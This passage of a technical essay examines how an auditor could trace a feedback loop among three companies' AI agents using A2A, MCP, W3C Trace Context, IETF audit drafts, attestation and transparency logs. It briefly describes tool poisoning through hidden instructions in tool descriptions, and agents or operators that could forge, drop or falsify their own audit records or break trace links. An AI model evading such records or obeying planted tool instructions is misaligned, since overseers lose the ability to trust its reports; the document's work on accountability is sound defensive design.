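Before ordering anything, A fetches B's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the supplier's domain. The card lists the agent's name, the organisation behind it, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and how to log in. Ghumare advises keeping the card public even though the agent requires a login, because new clients can't discover a card they need a login to read.

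The auditor can therefore establish that the supplier claims to use an agent, rather than a person, to handle orders. This is only a claim, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". The card may also have changed since the events under investigation, so the auditor needs a copy from the time of those events. A doesn't need a card, because it places the order rather than receiving it.

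A then sends its order:

```
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "m-2",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "parts": [ { "data": { "product": "P-12", "crates": 120 } } ]
  }
}
```

and B's server replies with a task:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-502",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" }
  }
}
```

According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, "role" is the only field in a message that describes the sender, and it shows only which side of the exchange the message came from. The recipient learns the sender's name from the login or signature that accompanies the message. If a supplier saved an order for 120 crates without the login or signature, its record would not show who placed the order.

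The "parts" hold the content as text, raw bytes, structured data or a link. Structured data suits the auditor best, because a program can read 100, 120 and 144 crates from three orders and detect the growth. A link is the riskiest, because the saved message contains only an address, and the page there may have changed since.

Google Cloud's *Task* specifies that B's server creates the task ID and the context ID. A task is one piece of work, while a context groups the tasks and messages of a longer interaction. A task can be submitted, working, or waiting for input or a login, and it can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Its state can also be "unspecified". The auditor can see from these states whether B accepted an order, refused it or stopped to ask a question.

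A finished task can't be reopened, so A's next order, for 144 crates, starts a new one. If A includes "ctx-7" again, B groups the orders together, and anyone with access can list them in sequence. If A's software leaves out "ctx-7", each order gets a new context and the sequence is harder to find. B may also answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, which leaves no task ID or state to follow.

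The retailer's own record depends on how A follows the task. If A asks for updates every ten minutes, it may miss a state that lasted two minutes. If B sends updates to an address the retailer has registered, the same update can arrive twice, so anyone counting updates has to remove duplicates.

A2A messages don't show what happens inside B. The protocol treats agents as opaque, so a client doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A company has good reasons for wanting this, but it means the auditor sees only the order going in and a confirmation coming out, and doesn't see B lower the reported stock in between.

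Set against the auditor's six needs, the two protocols offer this:

| Need | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Optional, unverified software names | A card for the receiving agent, a role for the sender |
| Who influenced whom | One call's arguments and result | One task's messages and result |
| Key that joins records | A reusable request id and an optional trace field | Task and context IDs known to both parties |
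| Order in time | No time in the fields above | The sequence of task states |
| Cause | Nothing on how the agent used the reply | Nothing on how the agent did the work |
| Coverage | Nothing | Cards for declared agents, but no list of their dealings |

Both describe a single exchange between two parties far better than "/v2/po" does. They provide much less information about cause, which concerns what happens inside an agent, and coverage, which concerns what happens outside the exchange.

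### Who keeps the messages

The protocols define the messages agents send but don't specify what companies keep. Messages between companies normally travel over encrypted web connections, so a network operator in the middle can see that the retailer's machine contacted the supplier's, when it did so, and roughly how much data passed. The operator can't read the order or the "Mcp-Name" header, because web encryption covers both the body and the headers. Only the two endpoints, and any gateway that one of them has allowed to decrypt its traffic, can see the content.

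An A2A server can list the tasks in a context, up to 100 per page, but it should list only those the caller has permission to see. The auditor would need the supplier's permission and would get only what the server had kept. The sample server in Ghumare's guide keeps its tasks in memory, so they disappear when the program stops. That is fine for a tutorial, but a company that copied it into production could lose a month of orders in a restart.

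MCP has a logging feature that lets a server send log messages to the client. The July version deprecates it and recommends OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for collecting such records. With either one, outsiders see the records only if a company keeps them and then shares them, by choice or because it is required to.

### Does the context survive when B passes work to C?

In the loop above, the context ID stops at B because C fetches the stock report with an MCP call, and MCP has no field for an A2A context. For a better test, suppose that when A's order arrives, B contacts C directly over A2A to send the new stock figure and ask for a fresh forecast.

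B is now the client, and C's server creates its own task ID and its own context ID. The three companies' records look like this:

| Company | Context IDs in its records |
|---|---|
| Retailer | ctx-7 |
| Supplier | ctx-7 and ctx-c4 |
| Forecaster | ctx-c4 |

The retailer's and forecaster's files have no ID in common. The supplier has both IDs, but the auditor can link them only if B's software recorded that it opened ctx-c4 because of ctx-7. Without that record, if B was handling thirty orders at the time, the auditor can't reliably guess which one led to the request.

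B could instead put "ctx-7" in its message to C. The field is optional, and a message that includes it joins the context it names. But B's server created that name, and C's server may have no such context. A cleaner option is the "referenceTaskIds" message field, which lists other tasks that provide background. If B listed task-502 there, the forecaster's record would contain an ID that also appears in the retailer's. B would have to choose to do this, and the forecaster would have to keep the list. It would also work badly for the ordinary stock report, since B would have to list a task for each of the hundreds of orders behind it.

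People who know A2A don't entirely agree about the context ID. At a standards meeting in July 2026, Parisa Foroughi described it as shared across agents that work towards the same objective. Brian Trammell replied that a working group could define what context IDs mean and add the definition to A2A. They can both be right, because several agents can share an ID if their developers arrange it, but a company can't assume that an unfamiliar developer's agent will pass one on. Trammell also said that companies already attach a trace ID to calls between their internal programs, which works in closed environments but not open ones.

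### What an outsider could see of MCP servers

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measures how much an outsider can learn about public MCP servers. Sohail was concerned with tool poisoning, in which a malicious server hides instructions to the agent in a tool's description. A company would want to check for this before letting its agents connect.

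The study separates three tiers of observability. The first covers the information in a public catalogue, such as a server's description, tags and protocol version. The second covers what a visitor learns on connecting, including how many tools there are and how well the server documents their inputs. In the third, a scanner examines the tools for signs of poisoning.

Sohail tried the addresses of all 29 remote servers in MCP's official registry and 150 servers from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers. The Smithery servers were the 50 most used, those ranked 201 to 250 and those ranked 1,001 to 1,050. Only 76 of the 179 addresses were reachable, so a registry is not a reliable list of running servers.

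| | Official registry | Smithery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 29 | 150 | 179 |
| Reachable | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Required a login | 10 | 53 | 63 |
| Open to scanning | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed later | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Cloudflare's network served 65 of the 76. Sohail measured the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of the shares. Cloudflare had 85.5%, three other networks had about 3.9% each and two had 1.3% each:

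0.855² + 3 × 0.039² + 2 × 0.013² ≈ 0.736

An index above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. The concentration is probably real, but the figure of 0.736 largely reflects where Sohail looked for servers. Sohail took about five times as many addresses from Smithery as from the official registry, and every reachable Smithery server was on Smithery's own domain. Only 11 of the 76 servers were outside Cloudflare's network. Even if all 11 were among the 20 from the official registry, Cloudflare would still serve 9 of those 20, and their index would be about 0.275. That is only just above the threshold, and 20 servers is a small sample.

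The conflict between security and observability comes from logins, which keep strangers from inspecting a server's tools as well as from using them. Logins closed 63 of the 76 servers to the scanner. All seven open servers passed the scan, but as Sohail acknowledges, this gives almost no information about how common poisoning is.

The conflict is less severe in practice because a company can get an account before it scans, as Sohail recommends. Sohail also recommends a public log of tool descriptions that a scanner could check without logging in. The measurements date from June 2025, before MCP's current version.

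For the auditor of the loop, the inability to see tool calls is a bigger obstacle than the logins. Sohail's probe never called a tool or observed anyone else calling one. Even on the seven open servers, an outsider could learn that a tool named "get_forecast" existed, but not that A had used it ten times.

### Attempts at a common standard

The IETF held two sessions on agents in Vienna in July 2026, each to consider forming a working group. The session on 21 July was about DAWN, a proposed group that would standardise how agents and tools find each other. Discovery matters to the auditor because a directory of agents is the closest thing to a list of what the records should cover.

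The participants disagreed about how far discovery should reach. According to the minutes published by the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla considered discovery across the whole internet implausible, and Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to limit the work to a single domain or organisation. Jari Arkko suggested finding something offered by a party one already knows and trusts. Any of these narrower versions might help the retailer find the supplier's agents, but none would give the auditor a list of strangers that also base their purchases on C's forecasts. Another participant wanted owners to be able to hide agents from some users, which is reasonable but would leave gaps in any directory.

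The DAWN minutes record no vote counts. Éric Vyncke, the IETF area director responsible for the session, said he was unsure whether a group would result, though he was more positive than before. He said the IETF's leadership would discuss the plan in October and a group could be ready for the November meeting in San Francisco.

Two days later, the session on agent communication, called agentproto, did take votes. They were not binding. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft in which speakers' names are provisional, give these results:

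| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants supported forming a group by three to one and rejected its proposed scope by about the same margin. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, cautioned that "correct" should not be read as "complete". The last row may matter more, because 137 people offered to write or review drafts but only 42 said they would implement the result, and a standard doesn't help an auditor if nobody's agents use it.

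China has taken a more centralised approach. Its first national standard on connecting AI agents has seven parts and includes a unified system for managing agents' identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the South China Morning Post. That system could spare an auditor inside China much of the work of matching names. But if the forecaster used the standard and the retailer and supplier did not, the auditor would have to translate between it and whatever they used.

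### How much to standardise

Developers have the clearest reason to want a common standard. At the agentproto session, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages, and custom code to connect them. Connecting every pair of 30 formats directly would take 435 translators (30 × 29 / 2), while connecting each format to a shared one would take only 30. An auditor could then read the logs with one program instead of 30.

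Standardising early also has risks. The agentproto proponents wanted a new layer for managing sessions between agents. Five days after they presented the idea, MCP released the version that removed its own sessions. Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties as evidence that agents need a better session protocol, but they could equally be evidence that nobody yet knows what the protocol should contain. A2A has changed quickly too. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to it, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had built a working example and then deciding which gaps to fill.

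Concentration is a different risk, and a common format does not necessarily cause it. Sohail's servers cluster because of where their owners host them, and an open format should make moving them easier. But a shared format also lets one gateway handle everyone's agents, and many companies might choose the same one for convenience. Its operator could then see more of the loop than any of the three companies, and a failure there would affect all of its customers at once.

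The best candidate for early standardisation seems to be Trammell's small proposal, an identifier and basic rules for how agents pass it along. MCP and A2A already have optional fields that could hold the identifier, so neither would need a new session layer, and the rules could survive changes to the rest of the message. Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem that the identifier would not solve. Sessions end and credentials expire, but an auditor who traces the identifier to an agent months later must still be able to find out who was responsible for that agent.

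## Linking one company's logs to another's

An identifier that agents pass along helps an auditor only if each company records it in its activity log, next to what its agent did. Two companies that both log their agents can record very different things.

### What an activity log can hold

Chan and colleagues describe logs that range from brief summaries to a full record of everything an agent did, with possible categories for tool use, reasoning, self-critique and memory. After agent A's first three orders, the retailer's log might contain any of these:

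| Level of detail | Example entry | What the auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Three orders, 364 crates in total | Very little, since a total hides growth |
| Each action | 08:02, ordered 100 crates from the supplier | The growth from 100 to 120 to 144 |
| Inputs and outputs | The forecast as A received it, the order as A sent it | What A had in front of it when it ordered |
| Internal steps | A's written reasoning, changes to its memory | A's stated reason for the order |
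| State of the agent | Model version, instructions, tools | Much of what a replay of A requires |

More detailed logs cost more to store and analyse, and they expose more about the people and companies involved. Logs can count as personal data under European law, for example when an agent has access to someone's files.

The retailer, as A's provider, keeps one log, and the companies whose services A calls keep others. Chan and colleagues expect the provider's log to be better for explaining how a tool affects the agent, and the service's log to show more about the tool's own effects. In the loop, the retailer's log can show that A ordered more just after a bleak forecast. The forecaster's log can't show that, but it can show that two hundred other customers fetched the same forecast that morning, which the retailer can't know. Companies that run services also have their own reasons to keep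 logs, such as spotting abuse.

Some of an agent's effects appear only after it has stopped running, so companies may have to keep its logs beyond that point. A user may also start a second agent with the first one's memory, and an auditor would then want to read the two logs as one. But customers who care about confidentiality want logs kept briefly or not at all. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google had a "no logging" arrangement for its language models that still kept logs for 72 hours. If the retailer kept A's log no longer than that and the loop repeated once a day, an auditor who arrived after ten rounds would find records of only the last three.

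### How distributed tracing works

Software engineers faced a smaller version of the problem of linking logs long before AI agents. When a customer clicks "buy", a shop's website may call a stock program, which calls a pricing program, which calls a tax program. If the page loads slowly, an engineer has to find out which program caused the delay, but each program keeps its own log.

The usual way to link logs is distributed tracing. The first program generates a random trace identifier, and every later program copies it into its own log and into each call it makes. Each program also generates an identifier for its own piece of work and sends it with the call, and the receiving program stores it as the parent identifier. The identifiers sent with a call are called the trace context. An engineer can then collect all the records with one trace identifier and use the parent identifiers to see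 which call led to which.

A standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), called Trace Context, puts both identifiers in one header. If A calls B, and B then calls C, the headers might be:

```
A to B
traceparent: 00-7b1e4c0a9d3f48e2b6a5c1d0f7e83b24-a1c93e5d70b2f846-01

B to C
traceparent: 00-7b1e4c0a9d3f48e2b6a5c1d0f7e83b24-5e0f92b84c6d1a37-01
```

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long number is the trace identifier, which stays the same. The shorter one changes because B replaces A's identifier with its own, so that C can name B's work as the parent. The last two digits are flags, and "01" means the sender may have kept a record of the call. None of these fields contains A's name, the person it acts for or the size of the order, so those details have to come from the logs.

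OpenTelemetry, the toolkit that the Model Context Protocol now recommends for logging, produces such records and standardises their fields. Each record, called a span, covers one piece of work and has a name, a start and end time, the identifiers above and any details the developer adds. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for labelling AI agents' work, such as invoking an agent, calling a model or running a tool, with fields for the agent's name and the conversation. If all three companies follow these conventions, an auditor can search three sets of logs for the same field.

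These conventions are less settled than Trace Context. At the end of 2025 the project still marked them as in development, so field names could change between releases. They also leave out the text of prompts and replies unless a company chooses to include it. That is a sensible default for privacy, but it puts many companies near the second row of the table above. The auditor would learn that A ran the forecasting tool at nine o'clock and that it took 340 milliseconds, but not what the forecast was.

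### Records that several companies can join

Tracing works well inside a company because one team can install the same software everywhere. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes extending it to agents that work across companies. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, and this section describes the version dated 7 September 2026.

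One motivating case is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To ask for a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake. Another case, which closely resembles A, is a procurement agent that manages orders and stock for weeks while its permissions change.

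In the draft, each party records its own conduct, so no central observer has to watch everyone. A service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. If the retailer's log shows an order for 100 crates and the supplier's shows one for 1,000, the auditor can see the mismatch.

A shared audit context links the companies' records. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to what came before, and the names of whoever is acting and, where relevant, whoever they act for. Kühlewind and Birkholz think W3C Trace Context could serve as a basis if fields for identity, delegation and permissions were added. The context could travel in HTTP headers, with names such as "Audit-Trace-ID" and "Audit-On-Behalf-Of", or inside the access token that an agent already presents. They haven't chosen between these options, and they describe the field names in their sample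 records as placeholders.

There are four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | Example from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | The buyer tells A to keep product P-12 in stock |
| Action | A call or similar event, at the point where it took effect | A's order arrives at the supplier |
| Delegation | One party giving another authority, with limits | The buyer lets A order up to 100 crates at a time |
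| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | The buyer raises the limit to 150 |

The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action records. In its overview, the agent writes them and services write "service records", which are not among the four record types. A later passage places the action record at the boundary where the action took effect, which for an order would be the supplier's. The worked example below follows the later passage.

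The records go to an audit store, preferably one run by someone other than the agent's operator. Alternatively, each agent could have its own store and send its records to the store of any agent it deals with, over their existing connection. This might help with the loop, depending on what the companies send. If the supplier sent the retailer only records of their dealings with each other, the retailer would learn nothing new. If it also sent later records from the same trace, the retailer would get the missing arrow from B to C.

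### One pass, joined by hand

For the easiest case, suppose every influence in the loop is a message that the sender pushes to the receiver. A sends an order to B, B sends the new stock figure to C, and C sends a new forecast to A. All three companies follow the draft and pass the context on. The supplier's record of the first order, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
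  "trace_id": "trace-r1",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-02T08:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-A-north" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "buyer-17" },
  "action": { "target": "agent-B", "operation": "order", "crates": 100 },
  "delegation_chain": ["buyer-17", "agent-A-north"]
}
```

The whole pass takes seven records in three companies' files, all with the trace identifier "trace-r1":

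| File | Event | Parent | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | int-1 | none | 08:00 | The buyer tells A to keep P-12 in stock |
| Retailer | del-1 | int-1 | 08:01 | The buyer lets A order up to 100 crates |
| Supplier | act-1 | int-1 | 08:02 | A orders 100 crates from B |
| Forecaster | act-2 | act-1 | 08:10 | B reports lower stock to C |
| Retailer | act-3 | act-2 | 08:20 | C sends A a worse forecast |
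| Retailer | auth-1 | act-3 | 08:25 | The buyer raises A's limit to 150 crates |
| Supplier | act-4 | act-3 | 08:26 | A orders 120 crates from B |

To join them, the auditor pulls every record with "trace-r1" out of the three files and starts from the last order. The parent of act-4 is act-3, in the retailer's file. The parent of act-3 is act-2, in the forecaster's file, and the parent of act-2 is act-1, back at the supplier. The parent of act-1 is the buyer's instruction. Read forwards, the four actions give

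A → B → C → A → B

which is the loop, plus the start of the next round.

The authorization record shows, as a plain trace would not, that a human buyer approved the larger order before it was placed. The buyer saw a worse forecast and a request for more stock, and had no reason to refuse.

This example makes linking look somewhat simpler than it is. A's software recorded act-3 as the parent of act-4, but A may also have read the weather and last week's sales, and the sample records in the draft have room for only one parent. B's stock figure reflects hundreds of orders, and its record could list only one of them. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to several earlier spans, including spans in other traces, and audit records would need something similar. Even then, a link would not prove that the forecast changed the order.

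### Declined in July, discussed in November

The draft is some way from being a standard, and nobody has to follow it yet. The usual first step at the IETF is a "birds of a feather" session, like the two on agents in Vienna. Kühlewind (2026) requested one in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and expected about 100 people. The request listed W3C Trace Context among existing practices and named OpenTelemetry, marked "TBD", as software that might implement the work.

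The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the public history doesn't include a reason. Duplication may have been a concern. In a May email thread, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including those for OAuth and workload identity. Kühlewind and Birkholz present their design as a way of combining what those groups produce, so some overlap is intended, but it raises the question of why a new group should do this work.

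Proposals at the IETF often need more than one attempt. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* mentions another proposal, for swapping the client and server roles in web connections, that had its first session at IETF 123 and returned with a charter at IETF 126. AUDIT got its session at IETF 127 in San Francisco, held from 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 30 of the session's 90 minutes for open discussion of scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It is unclear whether a working group will follow. Before the meeting, the architecture was still an individual draft that no IETF group had adopted, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it.

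A working group would mainly settle formats. The charter proposed in May excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so a law, a contract or a marketplace's rules would have to make companies keep the records.

Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, raised a more practical objection to that charter. He said it worked cleanly for services that use OAuth, but that consumer agents visit many shops where the only login is a session cookie or an API key. He asked for a form of evidence that doesn't depend on OAuth. He has a commercial interest here, but the point seems right. The September draft's HTTP headers would carry the context to a shop without OAuth, but they wouldn't ensure that the shop records it.

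### Where the link breaks

Some traces break through neglect. If B's software ignores headers it doesn't recognise, its message to C carries no trace context, and C's software starts a new trace. The auditor then has one trace that ends at B, the supplier, and another that begins at C, the forecaster.

A company may also replace the identifier on purpose. The W3C standard lets a gateway at the edge of a network start a new trace for incoming requests, because a stranger could send false identifiers or use them to overload the tracing system. The link between the two companies' logs is then lost permanently unless the gateway stores the old identifier beside the new one.

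B might start a new trace even if its developers have thought about it. In the flight example, all three agents are working on one traveller's request, so they naturally share an identifier. When B reports its stock, it is working for the supplier, and an engineer could reasonably treat the report as a separate task. The draft follows a user's request outwards, but nobody requested the loop as a whole, so it doesn't quite fit.

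Kühlewind and Birkholz also say that their architecture can't deal with a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. The auditor may still notice the gap. If the forecaster keeps no record of act-2, the retailer's act-3 still lists act-2 as its parent, so the auditor knows that a record is missing and roughly where. The supplier may also have a record of sending the report.

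#### Agents that wake on a schedule

The most damaging break for the loop needs no neglect or bad faith. In the more ordinary version of the example, nobody pushes anything to C or A. A timer wakes C, which fetches a stock report from B. Later a timer wakes A, which fetches a forecast from C and then orders from B. A timer has no trace context to pass on, so every run starts a new trace:

| Trace | What happened |
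|---|---|
| trace-a1 | A fetches a forecast from C, then orders 100 crates from B |
| trace-c1 | C fetches a stock report from B, then updates its forecast |
| trace-a2 | A fetches a forecast from C, then orders 120 crates from B |

Although every company has kept perfect records and passed on every identifier, the auditor still has three separate pieces of the record. The W3C header travels with a request, but B influences C, and C influences A, through replies. The missing links are in two databases. A's first order lowers a number in the supplier's stock table, which C reads hours later. C then stores a forecast, which A reads later still.

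The companies could fix this by attaching a record of origin to the data, though none of the three needs that record for its own purposes. The supplier would store the trace identifiers of the orders behind each stock figure and return them with the report. The forecaster would do the same with its forecasts. OpenTelemetry's links could hold the identifiers, but a report that reflects four hundred orders would need four hundred links. The forecaster would also learn how many orders the supplier had received.

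#### Clocks

Clock errors matter less when the identifiers survive. Suppose the forecaster records B's report at 07:55 instead of 08:10 because its clock is slow. Sorting by time would then put the report before the order that caused it. But act-2 lists act-1 as its parent, so the auditor knows the report came after the order.

The auditor can even use the parents to estimate how wrong the forecaster's clock is. If the other two clocks agree, the report must have arrived between A's order at 08:02 and C's forecast at 08:20, so the forecaster's clock is between 7 and 25 minutes slow. In the scheduled version, no parents link the traces, so the auditor has only the clocks. An error of fifteen minutes could then make C's visit to the supplier and A's order appear in the wrong sequence.

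#### Samples that don't match

Storing every trace is expensive, so busy services commonly keep a sample. Suppose each of the three companies keeps 10% of the passes through the loop, each choosing at random without regard to the others. The chance that all three keep their records of the same pass is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. The auditor can manage with any two companies' files if their logs are good. The chance that at least two companies keep the same pass is

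3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, which is better but still poor.

If the companies share one decision, the figure goes back up to 10%. The first party decides whether to keep the trace and sets the flag at the end of the W3C header, and the others follow it. Alternatively, all three apply the same rule to the trace identifier, for example by keeping every trace whose identifier falls in the lowest tenth of the possible values. Neither method needs any more storage. Over ten rounds, if each round has its own trace, the difference is large:

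| Sampling | A given round survives | At least one of ten rounds survives |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, all three files needed | 0.1% | 1% |
| Separate decisions, any two files enough | 2.8% | 25% |
| One shared decision | 10% | 65% |

If only one round survived, the auditor would see the ring but not the growth. To see the growth, the auditor could check the retailer's and supplier's ordinary accounts, which presumably contain every order.

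When companies share a decision about which traces to keep, they have to trust whoever makes it. A retailer with something to hide could flag every trace as not worth keeping, and an attacker could fill other companies' disks by flagging every trace to be kept. The W3C standard therefore treats the flag as a recommendation, which a company short of storage may ignore.

Many companies keep the traces that contain errors or long delays and discard most of the rest. This helps engineers find faults, but it would discard the loop's traces because each call in the loop succeeds quickly.

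### What the shared context gives away

A context that lets an auditor follow work from company to company also reveals some information about each company to the others. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it exposes a workflow's existence, shape and rough size, along with the name or pseudonym of every earlier participant. They add that people already use data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets.

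Suppose that, in the pushed version of the loop, B passes A's context to C unchanged. The forecaster can then see from the delegation chain that the retailer buys from this supplier and that buyer-17 is in charge. If the trace identifier stays the same in every round, C can count the rounds. The parent identifiers show which request led to which. A supplier might not want a forecaster to have its customer list, since the forecaster may also work for its competitors.

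The draft's remedy is to replace the delegation chain with an opaque identifier at the company's border. The retailer sends "x91" in place of "buyer-17, agent-A-north" and keeps the mapping in its own audit store. An authorized auditor can ask the retailer to look up x91. This is safer than handing over a key that reveals every agent's name, because the retailer can disclose that one chain without exposing its other agents.

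But x91 hides only the actors. The trace identifier still passes between companies, so C can count the rounds, and the parent identifiers still show the shape. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only particular auditors can read it. This would suit a regulator whose public key everyone has in advance, but not an affected company or a researcher who gets involved only after the harm. And if B forwards the encrypted value unchanged, C can recognise it the next time it arrives, so the value itself works as an identifier.

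The companies could instead replace the trace identifier each time it passes from one company to another, using "trace-r1" inside the retailer, "s8" at the supplier and "f3" at the forecaster. C would then learn very little. The auditor would need the retailer's and the supplier's translation tables to reconstruct the pass, and the forecaster's table to reconstruct the step back to A. To anyone without the tables, the result looks the same as if a gateway had removed the identifiers. The companies therefore have to keep the tables as long as the logs, and an auditor can't tell from outside whether a company has done so.

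## Showing that records are authentic and complete

An auditor who combines the three companies' logs relies on each company to have recorded events honestly. The retailer may have to pay for depleting the supplier's stock, so it has a reason to understate A's orders in its log. In many systems the agent writes the log, in which case A supplies the evidence about its own conduct.

Suppose the retailer's log says that A's third order was for 144 crates. Somebody other than A's recorder may have written that entry. The recorder may have been running modified software, or someone may have edited the number afterwards. The entry may also be perfectly genuine while the next one is missing. Each possibility calls for a different check:

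| Question | Mechanism | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the record? | Digital signature | The signer wrote something false |
| What software was running? | Remote attestation | Approved software received false data |
| Has anyone altered the record since? | Transparency log with outside witnesses | The record was false from the start |
| Did anyone leave a record out? | Comparison with another party's record | Both parties left it out |

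### Whose signature is on the record

A company can sign a log entry much as it signs a web request, so that anyone with its public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since. What a signature proves depends on who signed. If the supplier signs a log entry recording that A ordered 144 crates, the signature proves only that the supplier made that claim. If A signed the order itself and the supplier kept the signed message, the supplier can't inflate the number and the retailer can't easily deny the order. A confirmation signed by B protects the retailer in the same way.

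A signature doesn't stop the signer from writing a false record, or from later signing a backdated second version. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service separate from the agent to sign the records with its own key. They think an agent that records itself can produce useful data for engineers but can't, by itself, give an outsider evidence that nobody can later disown.

### Checking what software was running

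A separate recorder helps little if the retailer's staff can replace it with one that skips large orders. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence about the software that produced a record. The IETF's framework for it is called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), and a typical check goes like this:

1. As the recorder's machine starts, protected hardware computes a hash, or digest, of each program it loads.
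2. The hardware signs the hashes with a key that the programs can't read. RATS calls the result evidence.
3. A verifier checks that the hardware is genuine and compares the hashes with reference values, the hashes of approved programs.
4. The verifier issues a signed result, which the recorder attaches to its records.

In the May email thread about the proposed auditing group, Sato (2026) suggested tying the key that signs the records to the attested environment, so that a compromised agent couldn't forge or drop its own records. Sato was promoting his own draft and gave no test results, but the approach makes sense because an agent that takes over its own process would still lack the recorder's key.

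The reference values are likely to be a problem when attestation is used between companies. If the retailer draws up the list of approved hashes itself, attestation shows only that the retailer ran the software it chose, so someone independent has to review each version. Attestation may also not cover the model. If A calls a model that another company hosts, attesting the retailer's machine covers only the program that makes the call. Kühlewind and Birkholz make attestation optional and suggest that a record can note when evidence was unavailable.

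### Making alterations visible

The simplest protection against later edits is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changes A's third order from 144 crates to 120, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth entry. The technique is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

But someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system that keeps a hash-chained log, states that only a hash stored outside the system would reveal a complete rewrite.

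A transparency log provides that outside copy. The IETF's general design for one is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which became a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how a company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The standard's examples come from software, where a statement might list a program's components, but the design also applies to other supply chains, such as hardware. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' records, but nobody has yet written the detailed rules for that use.

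#### Proving one order out of four

The receipt has to prove that a record is in the log without making the auditor download everything else. Transparency services commonly do this with a hash tree. Suppose the log contains A's first four orders:

```
                root
              /      \
          h12          h34
         /   \        /   \
       h1     h2    h3     h4
       |      |     |      |
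      100    120   144    173   crates
```

The service hashes each record to get h1 to h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root.

To prove that the third order is in the log, the service gives the auditor only h4 and h12. The auditor already has the record for 144 crates and computes the rest, where *H* is the hash function:

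h3 = *H*(record of 144 crates)

h34 = *H*(h3, h4)

root = *H*(h12, h34)

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies two steps for checking such a receipt. The auditor recomputes the root from the record and the proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. If the retailer hands over a record for 120 crates instead, h3 changes, so h34 and the root change too, and the signature check fails.

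Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for eight records needs three hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

The auditor never sees the other three orders. However, if a record held only the number of crates, the auditor could hash every plausible number until one matched h4, so each record should include a random value as well. Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn that registering even a bare hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. Anyone who can read the log could learn how busy an agent is.

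#### Witnesses and timing

The transparency service could rewrite the log, or show the retailer one version and the auditor another, and both versions would have valid receipts. A witness, run by someone else, guards against this by keeping the log's latest checkpoint, which is typically its size and root with the service's signature. When the log grows, the witness requests a consistency proof, which shows that the new log contains the old one unchanged. If the auditor and the witness have checkpoints of the same size with different roots, the service's signatures prove that it signed two different versions of the log.

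Trading partners can help verify each other's records. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's record includes a hash of the first agent's record. If the supplier's log similarly included a hash of the retailer's record of each order, the retailer couldn't later edit that record without creating a mismatch.

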